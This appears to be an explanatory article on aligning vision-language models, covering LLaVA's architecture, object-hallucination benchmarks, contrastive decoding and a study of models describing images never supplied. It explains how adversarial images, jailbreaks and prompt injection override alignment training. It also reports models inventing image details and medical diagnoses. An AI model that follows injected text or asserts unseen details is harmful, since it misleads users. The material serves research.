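# Why image inputs make vision-language models harder to align: hallucination and adversarial images

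## How images enter a language model and what its safety training covers

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to read documents, describe photographs and operate computer screens. Developers usually build one by attaching an image-processing network to an existing language model. That language model has often been through alignment training, which is further training meant to make it behave as developers and users want, for example by answering honestly and refusing dangerous requests.

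Images complicate this training in two ways. Vision-language models sometimes describe things that the picture does not show. Attackers can also alter a picture's pixels, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model drops behaviour it learned in training. Researchers study both problems largely on open models, whose weights anyone can download. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is a convenient example because it has few components, all of them public.

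### One image, step by step

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from a vision encoder, a projector and a backbone. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), and theirs comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The projector is a small two-layer network that converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The backbone is the language model itself, here Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

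When a user submits a photograph of a bowl of apples on a kitchen table, the software first resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 338,688 numbers in total. The encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels on a side, giving 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It turns each patch from 588 numbers into a vector of 1,024. The encoder's layers also pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of apple can include information about the bowl. The projector then converts each vector to a new length, which *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives as 5,120 numbers, the same as a word vector in the larger version of the backbone.

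Those 576 projected vectors are the image tokens. Text reaches the backbone in tokens too, each a word or part of a word, and the backbone looks up a vector for each one in a fixed table. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes the order of the combined sequence: the developer's standing instructions, then the image tokens, then the user's question. From there the backbone does what it would do with text alone and computes a probability for each next token of the answer:

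p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. The formula doesn't require the answer to depend on the image. If the question alone makes "apples" a likely reply, the model can give "apples" a high probability whatever the image tokens contain. Researchers call this text-only expectation the language prior. They use the term grounding for the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows.

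### How the parts learn to work together

The training recipe goes back to the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained in two stages in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. Then, in visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the backbone together on questions and answers about images. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 caption pairs and then 665,000 instruction examples, and training took about 26 hours on eight GPUs. Using two stages may not matter much for ordinary performance. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Karamcheti and colleagues in which a single stage did equally well.

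A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote 158,000 of the examples in LLaVA's instruction data. It received human-written captions and the coordinates of labelled objects, but not the photographs, and was asked to write questions and answers in the tone of an assistant looking at the photograph. Any details it added beyond the captions and labels were guesses, and LLaVA was then trained on them as correct answers.

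Invented content in the detailed training descriptions would seem to explain a good deal of hallucination, and Liu and colleagues accept that the descriptions may contain some. But in the LLaVA-1.5 paper they also report that hallucination fell significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 × 448. They think hallucination arises when training answers mention details too fine for the model to make out at its input resolution, so the model learns to state details it cannot see. The resolution result fits this account but does not rule out invented content as another cause.

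Some developers add preference training, in which they collect pairs of answers to the same input, label the better answer in each pair, and train the model towards it. LLaVA-1.5 has no such stage. Its instruction mixture has ten components, none of which is a safety dataset. They include visual question answering, reading text in images, describing regions of a picture and 40,000 text-only conversations.

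### Other ways of joining images to text

A cross-attention model keeps the image vectors in a list separate from the words, and extra layers inside the backbone let each word position draw on them. DeepMind's Flamingo works this way, with learned gates that control how much image information comes through. LLaVA-1.5 is a later model without cross-attention. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than IDEFICS, a Flamingo-like model with 80 billion parameters, on the tests where Liu and colleagues had scores for both. Some newer models still use cross-attention. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Google's T5Gemma 2, in which one network reads image tokens and words together and a second network attends to the first one's output as it writes the answer.

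*More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native multimodal training as training a single model from scratch on images and text mixed together. This differs from adding images to a finished language model, but the training loss still counts only the text tokens. Training therefore rewards a faithful representation of an image only where it helps the model predict words, and the language prior can already help predict some of them.

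The labels for these designs are inconsistent. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies LLaVA as "late fusion", while *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies it as "early fusion". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) classifies models by when images entered the training, so it counts Kimi K2.5, a large open model, as early fusion. An and colleagues classify models by how the parts connect and call Kimi "mid-fusion", noting that it has a separate vision encoder. It is easier to ask whether a model has a separate encoder and whether its backbone was first trained on text alone.

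Most open models still use a vision encoder. An and colleagues call encoder-based designs the dominant approach and list Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 among them. Many now compress the image more than LLaVA-1.5 does. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how InternVL3.5 merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, and Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patch vectors down to 256. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is an exception. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it has no vision encoder and maps raw patches into the backbone's input space with a single matrix multiplication.

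| Model | Input size in pixels | From pixels to vectors | Image tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | CLIP encoder, two-layer projector | 576 | Liu and colleagues |
| InternVL3.5 | 448 × 448 per view | Encoder, then 2 × 2 merging | 256 per view | *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | SigLIP encoder, then averaging | 256 | *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* |
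| Gemma 4 31B | Variable | Frozen encoder, then 3 × 3 averaging | Up to 1,120 | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma 4 12B | Variable | One matrix applied to 48 × 48 patches | Up to 1,120 | Google DeepMind |

It is harder to tell how closed frontier models take in images. An and colleagues compare only open models and ones with a documented architecture, and they include no GPT or Claude model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* names Gemini among the systems that train on images from the beginning. Results from LLaVA-style models may therefore apply less to some commercial systems than to others, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

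In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and varied when image data was introduced. With the total data fixed, adding images late improved caption prediction but worsened prediction of ordinary text. The caption advantage shrank as models grew, roughly with the square root of model size, while the text penalty stayed the same. They also estimated that one text token helped caption prediction only about 1.3% as much as one caption token. When they continued training on captions alone, the model's text ability collapsed. These are small models, and the study measured prediction loss rather than refusals or honesty. Still, the results make it risky to assume that whatever a backbone learned from text will survive image training or carry over to images.

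### What the backbone learned from text

After pretraining, a language model continues text but has no particular tendency to admit ignorance or refuse requests. Alignment training teaches it to do both, either by having it imitate example conversations or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's comparisons between answers into a reward. The language models that LLaVA-style models are built on went through pretraining and alignment training as text-only systems.

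Language models vary in how much safety training they have had. Vicuna v1.5, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, had only supervised training on about 150,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so it learned when to refuse only from those conversations. LLaMA-2-Chat also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues tried both and found that Vicuna v1.5 gave the best overall results on benchmarks of visual ability, but they did not compare refusals.

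Developers have done more in recent models. Google DeepMind included examples of hedging and declining to answer in Gemma 4's later training to reduce hallucination, and reports better factual accuracy with no loss elsewhere. It also ran safety tests on both image and text inputs, without external filters, and found "minimal policy violations" for both. This is the developer's summary of its own tests, but it shows that checking image safety had become routine by 2026.

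A VLM hallucinates when it makes a statement about a supplied image that the image does not support. In an example from the LLaVA-1.5 paper, a user shows the model a beach beside a city skyline, asks what is happening in the desert, and tells it to point out any factual error in the question. The first LLaVA replies that the scene is set in a desert and adds that this is unusual for a beach.

Hallucination is partly an alignment problem, because a model that cannot make something out could tell the user so, and whether it does depends on its training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as mainly a matter of reliability, since no attacker needs to be involved, which is fair but incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on questions from visually impaired people, some of which could not be answered from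 the accompanying photograph. With no special instruction, the model recognised 11.1% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt told it to reply "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, it recognised 67.8%. The weights and photographs were the same both times, so poor perception cannot explain the whole gap. By default the model asserts things it has no evidence for, whereas an honest assistant should admit that it cannot tell without being instructed to.

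An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model produce a chosen output. In a harmless case, the attacker might adjust the pixels of a kitchen photograph until the model reports a sailing boat. If the chosen output is one that the model has learned to refuse, the image overrides the model's alignment training without changing its weights.

An image that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak, the general name for any input that does this. Jailbreaks don't require images. For example, a visitor might use an elaborate role-play to get a museum's guide model to write limericks about the gift shop when it was trained to discuss only the exhibits. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a user photographs a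 recipe and asks for the list of ingredients, but the page also contains an instruction in small print for AI readers to recommend a brand of flour. The model includes the recommendation in its answer, and the user, who did nothing wrong, may never find out about the instruction.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A text token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Language models of Vicuna's generation have vocabularies of tens of thousands of entries, and Gemma 4 has one of 262,000. To change a sentence, an attacker has to swap one entry for another, because no token lies partway between "apple" and "pear".

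The image has 338,688 values, each from 0 to 255, which is fine enough to treat as nearly continuous. Researchers usually limit an attack with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one value. A common ε is 8/255, which allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction and so up to 17 settings per value. One photograph then has up to about 10^416,700 permitted versions, and most would look much the same to a person. By comparison, a run of 576 text tokens, as many as an image takes up in LLaVA-1.5, has about 10^3,100 possibilities even with Gemma 4's large vocabulary, and nearly all are gibberish.

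An attacker can search the image efficiently, which matters more than the raw number of pixel values. Every step from pixel to answer is differentiable, so the attacker can compute a gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the log-probability of a chosen answer. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for all 338,688 values. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i and δᵢ is the change made to it, the combined effect on the log-probability is approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ. If every δᵢ is kept within ε, that sum can reach ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|, so hundreds of thousands of individually negligible changes can together produce a different answer. The approximation holds only for small changes, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the gradient as they go.

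Text has gradients too, but following them leads to points between word vectors that match no token. The attacker must instead try actual replacement tokens and see which ones help. This makes attacks on text slower, but they can still succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues cite optimised text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although the attackers never had those models' weights.

During text-only training, every vector that entered the backbone came from its vocabulary table. The image tokens produced by the projector need not match any entry in that table. This difference may matter for alignment because even an ordinary photograph can give the backbone a kind of input that no refusal example covered.

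All of this assumes a white-box attacker, who has access to the model's weights and gradients. Anyone who downloads LLaVA-1.5 has this access. Schaeffer and colleagues' optimised images succeeded against every white-box model they attacked. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the replies, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does.

Studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts judged successful. If 40 of 100 altered kitchen photographs make the model mention a boat, the ASR is 40%. If success requires the model to describe the boat and leave out the apples, the same 100 replies might give an ASR of 15%. Studies define success differently, so their rates can be compared only after checking what each one counted.

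## Invented objects in early models: the POPE tests

The easiest hallucination to count is an object that a model mentions but the picture does not contain. By 2018, researchers were counting these in captioning systems that wrote one short sentence per photograph, and they later applied the same count to vision-language models.

### Counting objects in captions

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure with the name CHAIR. It uses COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 common kinds. A program looks for those 80 kinds in a caption, allowing for synonyms such as "player" for "person". It then compares them with the annotators' outlines and with captions that people wrote for the same photograph. There are two versions of the score:

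CHAIRᵢ = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

Suppose a caption for the kitchen photograph mentions apples, a bowl, a table and a fork, but the photograph shows no fork. One of the four objects is invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 25%, and the whole caption counts as a failure for CHAIRₛ.

In 2018, image captioners invented an object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the standard test. To find out why, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a separate model that predicted each word from the earlier words alone. The captioners that invented objects most often tended to make mistakes that this text-only model also tended to predict, which is an early measurement of the language prior. Words such as "sitting" and "top" often came just before the mention of a dining table that wasn't in the image. Training that directly rewarded CIDEr,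 a score for resemblance to human captions, could increase these errors. It raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6% for one captioner, TopDown, while also improving its CIDEr score.

CHAIR is harder to interpret for a model that can write at any length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for a "short caption" of each image and then for a "brief description". The original LLaVA averaged 64 words for the first request and 91 for the second, and its CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. mPLUG-Owl's score rose from 25.4% to 76.8% as its answers grew from 36 words to 99.

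Longer captions are more likely to contain an invented object partly because they mention more objects. If one mentioned object in ten is invented, independently of the others, a caption with three objects has a 27% chance of containing an invention and a caption with eight has a 57% chance. But LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%, so a larger share of the objects in its longer answers were invented. Changing the prompt reversed the order of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, on CHAIRᵢ. InstructBLIP had the best scores under both prompts, and it wrote only about eight words each time. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words, so length probably varied too little to reveal one.

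The program that finds the objects is another weak point. Datta and Sundararaman (2025) checked 100 LLaVA captions by hand and found that rule-based parsing detected only 59% of the objects mentioned (*Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*). Researchers still use CHAIR, with precautions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) fixes the prompt and caps answers at 512 tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports how many of the real objects a caption mentions, so that a model can't look better by saying less.

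### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as an alternative. It asks the model direct questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", instead of requesting a caption. They wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones.

They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test with 3,000 questions each. The random version draws on any absent kind of object. The popular version uses the kinds that appear most often across the dataset, and the adversarial version uses those that most often accompany the objects in the picture. For the bowl of apples, the three versions might ask about a zebra, a person and a fork. ("Adversarial" here refers only to the choice of question. Nobody alters any pixels.)

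POPE reports accuracy along with three other figures. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms. F1, which Li and colleagues treat as the main score, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 1,500 questions right and 1,500 wrong. Its accuracy and precision are both 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 66.7%, which looks mediocre rather than worthless. A model that always answers "no" has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero.

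MultiModal-GPT really did answer "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial versions. Li and colleagues' main results, in per cent, were:

| Model (2023) | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
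| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

Three of the five models barely distinguished present objects from absent ones. InstructBLIP did much better, but the share of absent objects it wrongly confirmed rose from about 16% in the random version to about 45% in the adversarial version, while its recall barely changed.

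Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA was answering "yes" to nearly everything, so its F1 could not vary much. Their comparison with captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,303 and 1,445 objects, and only 0 and 5 of those appeared in the captions the same models wrote. The short answers therefore seem to reflect what these two models would say unprompted.

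Later models did not all share the bias towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5, released later in 2023, answered "yes" to only about 39% of the random questions on COCO, although half of the objects asked about were present. The bias also varies with the images used. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), which also tested LLaVA-1.5 on two other image collections, still describes a tendency towards "yes".

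### Which objects models invent, and when

The drop from random to adversarial questions suggests that models' answers depend on which objects usually appear together. Li and colleagues checked this in captions from four models. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common of COCO's 80 kinds. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables. Developers had built most of these models' instruction data from COCO photographs, so the training data had the same imbalance.

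This is a correlation, since Li and colleagues did not retrain a model on different data. One would also expect it from any system that guesses when it cannot identify an object, because the most common object is the most likely to be right.

The words a model has already written can also lead it to invent objects. Datta and Sundararaman looked at the objects that LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl invented in captions for 2,000 images. In 20% of cases for LLaVA and 16% for mPLUG-Owl, the invented object was the one that appears most often in the training data with something the caption had already mentioned. Once a caption contains "knife", for example, "fork" becomes more likely whether or not the picture shows one.

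Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tie hallucination to co-occurrence, uncertainty and position in the text. They measure each with a score:

- For co-occurrence, they take each invented object and every other object in the description, and divide the number of descriptions that mention both by the sum of the numbers that mention each. They then add up the results.
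- For uncertainty, they use −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the object's word. A word with a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one with 20% scores 1.61.
- For position, they divide the place of the word in the description by the description's length.

Descriptions with invented objects had higher co-occurrence scores. This comparison is of limited value because the formula as printed adds up scores only over invented objects, so a description without any automatically scores zero. Invented objects also had higher uncertainty scores than real ones and clustered towards the end of descriptions. The uncertainty result is more useful because it means the model's probabilities give some indication that an object may be wrong, even though the text sounds equally confident throughout. Zhou and colleagues used all three factors to build training data for a second model that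 corrects descriptions.

They attribute the position effect to early mistakes and uncertainty accumulating and affecting later words. Rohrbach and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2018, with the invented object appearing on average at the sixth word of nine. A simpler possible explanation is that descriptions begin with the large, obvious objects and mention the uncertain ones last.

*Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for that second explanation. Its test, ROPE, marks five objects in an image with red boxes and asks the model to name each one from a list of 50 kinds. The order of the objects is fixed, so the model can't name the hard ones last. Under these conditions, position made very little difference, but uncertainty still predicted errors. Naming boxed objects differs from free description, so accumulation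 may still matter in long text.

ROPE was designed mainly to compare asking models about five objects at once with asking about them one at a time. Most models did worse with five. On images from outside the training data, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 named 42.7% of objects correctly when asked about them individually and 27.6% when asked about all five together. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, scored 63.5% and 63.3%, and two open models did better with the joint question. All the models did worse on sets of five different objects than on sets of five objects of the same kind.

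Chen and colleagues showed how easily preceding text can lead a model to ignore an image. They asked LLaVA models about four objects of one kind and then a fifth of another kind, and supplied the correct names for the first four. When asked about the fifth object alone, the models named it correctly 23% of the time. After the four names, accuracy fell almost to zero, and nearly every wrong answer repeated the earlier name. Correct context should have helped a model that was using the image, but these models had learned to continue the pattern in the text, where a list of four apples is usually followed by another apple.

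### Testing the encoder, projector and backbone separately

Any of a VLM's three components could cause the model to invent an object. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the components of LLaVA models one at a time.

To test the backbone, Jing and colleagues replaced the image with a written list of the objects in it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 85.1% on adversarial POPE questions with the image, and its backbone scored 99.7% with the list. They conclude that the encoder or the projector is the main cause of hallucination. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because the list contains the answer and the backbone only has to read it. The test cannot show how the backbone behaves when the visual evidence is weak and its language prior favors a different answer. The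 list also helped much less with questions about attributes and relations between objects. On relations, the backbone scored 63.2% from text and LLaVA scored 67.6% from the image.

In a test of the encoder, CLIP had to match each image to one of two short captions, one naming an object that was there and one naming an object that wasn't. It chose correctly 83.3% of the time on POPE's random objects and 86.0% on the adversarial ones, which often occur alongside objects in the image. The encoder therefore makes mistakes, but it made no more of them with co-occurring objects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, however, scored 91.3% on random questions and 84.3% on adversarial ones. This hints that the bias toward familiar combinations of objects arises after the encoder, although the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

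Simple classifiers trained on the image vectors before and after projection scored 72.0% and 70.8% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so the projector loses little information. Jing and colleagues then compared projected image vectors with the word vectors of matching captions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities were only 0.03 to 0.06, and the researchers suggest this poor alignment may cause hallucination. But LLaVA answers most POPE questions correctly with vectors like these, so the backbone evidently can use image tokens whose vectors are unlike those of words.

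### Subtracting what the model would have said anyway

If the language prior is pushing a model towards "fork", one remedy is to estimate that effect and subtract it. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. Their method needs no training and instead changes decoding, the step that picks each next token from the model's scores.

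The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the clean image and once with a copy covered in random noise. Each run gives every possible token a logit, a raw score that becomes a probability after normalisation. With the noisy copy the model has to rely more on expectation. In one of Leng and colleagues' examples, a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" falls as the noise increases and the model comes to favour "yellow" and "green". The method combines the two runs:

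new score = (1 + α) × logit(clean) − α × logit(distorted)

Leng and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose "fork" scores 2.0 with the clean image and 1.9 with the noisy one, while "knife" scores 1.8 and 0.5. Ordinary decoding would choose "fork". The new score for "fork" is 2 × 2.0 − 1.9 = 2.1, and for "knife" it is 2 × 1.8 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the choice changes to "knife". The method favors "knife" because its score depends on the picture, while the score for "fork" barely drops when noise obscures the image.

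The subtraction can also favor words that make no sense. If "giraffe" scored −4 with the clean image and −12 with the noisy one, its new score would be 4 and it would beat both. To prevent this, the method discards any token whose probability with the clean image is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 5.8 points in accuracy and 7.4 in F1 across models and datasets. On the random version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% and its F1 from 81.3% to 87.2%. When GPT-4V graded longer answers to 60 questions about 24 images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 10.

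LLaVA-1.5 improved on POPE mainly by confirming more of the objects that were present. On the adversarial version, its recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but its precision fell, and it wrongly confirmed about 22% of absent objects, up from about 15%. The remedy had therefore made this model worse by POPE's measure of invented objects. InstructBLIP did improve as intended, with fewer false confirmations and nearly unchanged recall.

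Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the gains on POPE have nothing to do with reducing hallucination. They found that noise made LLaVA-1.5 answer "no" more often, whereas the theory had predicted more invented objects. Subtracting this lean towards "no" pushes answers towards "yes", which helps where the model was saying "no" too much and hurts elsewhere. On random COCO questions, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% as "yes" answers rose from 39.2% to 46.4%. On adversarial questions from another image collection, where the model already leaned towards "yes", accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

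Their other objection is that Leng and colleagues compared the method with a baseline of sampling, which picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In Yin and colleagues' example, a model asked about an absent phone assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling gives the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. The rule against implausible tokens discards anything below a tenth of 91.2%, which removes "yes", so the model always answers "no". Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, has the same effect and needs no extra computation. With greedy decoding alone, LLaVA-1.5 scored 87.1% on the random COCO questions, close to the 87.7% that Leng and colleagues reported for their full method. Yin and colleagues also report comparable gains from sham remedies, such as adding a request to answer "yes" if possible.

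For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, this seems decisive. It does not settle whether the method helps with free descriptions, which have no "yes" or "no" answer to shift, but there are problems there too. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) finds that contrastive methods fail to keep long answers tied to the image and notes that they need two passes through the model for every token. *ClearSight* (2025) says that subtracting the language prior can make text less coherent. This criticism has had limited effect on the field. *CHASD* (2026) calls contrastive decoding a dominant approach, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still presents it as effective against invented objects.

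### What POPE can still measure

The 2023 scores are out of date, and by 2025 the better open models did so well on POPE that mistakes in COCO's labels affected the results. For *RePOPE* (2025), Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Where the official answer was "yes", it was wrong for 9.3% of questions and debatable for another 13.8%. Where it was "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The errors included a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley labeled as broccoli, and people in the background who were not labeled at all.

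Neuhaus and Hein then rescored 17 open models, dropping the debatable questions. On the original labels, average F1 ran from 85.7% to 90.1%, so small changes could reorder the list, and the corrections favoured some models much more than others:

| Model | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels | "Yes" answers, original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) | 54.0% |
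| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) | 41.2% |

When the official labels wrongly list a motorcycle, a model gains a point for confirming it and loses one for correctly denying it. Most of the label errors were of this kind, so the original test favoured models that readily answered "yes".

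Label errors can account for most of the remaining mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) studies systems that decide, after one look at an image, whether to examine it further. Its system gave 234 one-look answers that were wrong according to POPE's labels. The label was wrong in 137 of these cases and 41 more were ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors. With the corrected labels, 98% of the one-look answers were right.

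Relabelling doesn't make the questions harder, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding other tests, especially DASH-B, which keeps the yes/no format but uses absent objects that models find more difficult. Jing and colleagues' QA-VisualGenome has questions about attributes and relations, such as whether a dog is red or is standing on a table, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA got only about two-thirds of these right. On ROPE, GPT-4o named 54.5% of objects correctly when all five were different and the images were new. Every POPE question also comes with its picture, so the test cannot detect a model that would answer just as confidently without one.

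## Answers about images that were never supplied: the Mirage study

Asking a model the same question without the picture is a simple way to test whether its answer depends on the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on leading commercial models in the Stanford University study *Mirage*. They call it a mirage when a model describes an image that nobody supplied and shows no doubt about it. For example, when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for the number on a licence plate without attaching a photograph, it gave a complete number and added that the plate was from Texas.

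### Questions with nothing attached

The researchers built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting, birds and circuit diagrams. They sent each question as text alone, with no other instructions. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added a sentence asking the model to answer from the image. GPT-5 then judged whether each response said the image was missing or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

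Every frontier model tested in the Mirage study had an average mirage rate above 60%, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models invented different details. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When three models were asked about the same missing astronomical picture, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

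When Asadi and colleagues added a common evaluation prompt that tells the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates of answering about missing images rose to between 90% and 100%. Falsely stating that the message had an attachment also raised the rates. The companies' own chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the same models did through the API that programmers use. The researchers suspect that the chat products have extra safeguards, but these also failed when the message gave a false attachment count.

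The measure is a little crude. The judge looked for an admission or a sign of doubt, and its instructions did not tell it to check whether the response described anything visual. A confident general answer would therefore count as a mirage, which could inflate the rates somewhat, though the published examples clearly describe pictures.

### Diagnoses from missing scans

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without attaching an image. They did this for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

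"Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diagnoses of disease together clearly outnumbered them. The frequent ones included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, the user could receive a cancer diagnosis from a model that had received no image.

The request stated that there was one attachment, imitating the notes that some software adds when an image is present. The test therefore resembles cases where software records an upload that never arrived. It covers only one model and one wording, and it cannot show why the answers skew towards disease. People who ask for a diagnosis often have something wrong with them, and published medical images probably show disease more often than health, so a model that guesses from its training data would also report disease more often.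 Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a formal report on a missing chest X-ray and reported no abnormality.

### The mirage score

Invented descriptions can still lead to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six well-known benchmarks, with and without the images. Three cover general or academic subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three cover medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). They summarise the results with a ratio:

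mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that scores 60% without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 75%. The four models' mirage scores averaged between 70% and 80%. Scores by benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

Asadi and colleagues do not correct the ratio for lucky guesses. With four options per question, a model that picks at random gets 25% right, so it makes sense to subtract 25 points from both accuracies. The example then becomes (60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or about 0.64. The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, where all 430 questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing gives 50%. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have an uncorrected mirage score of 0.63.

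They do publish enough figures to correct nine of the scores. MMMU-Pro has four options per question in their version, and the other two benchmarks in the table have five:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
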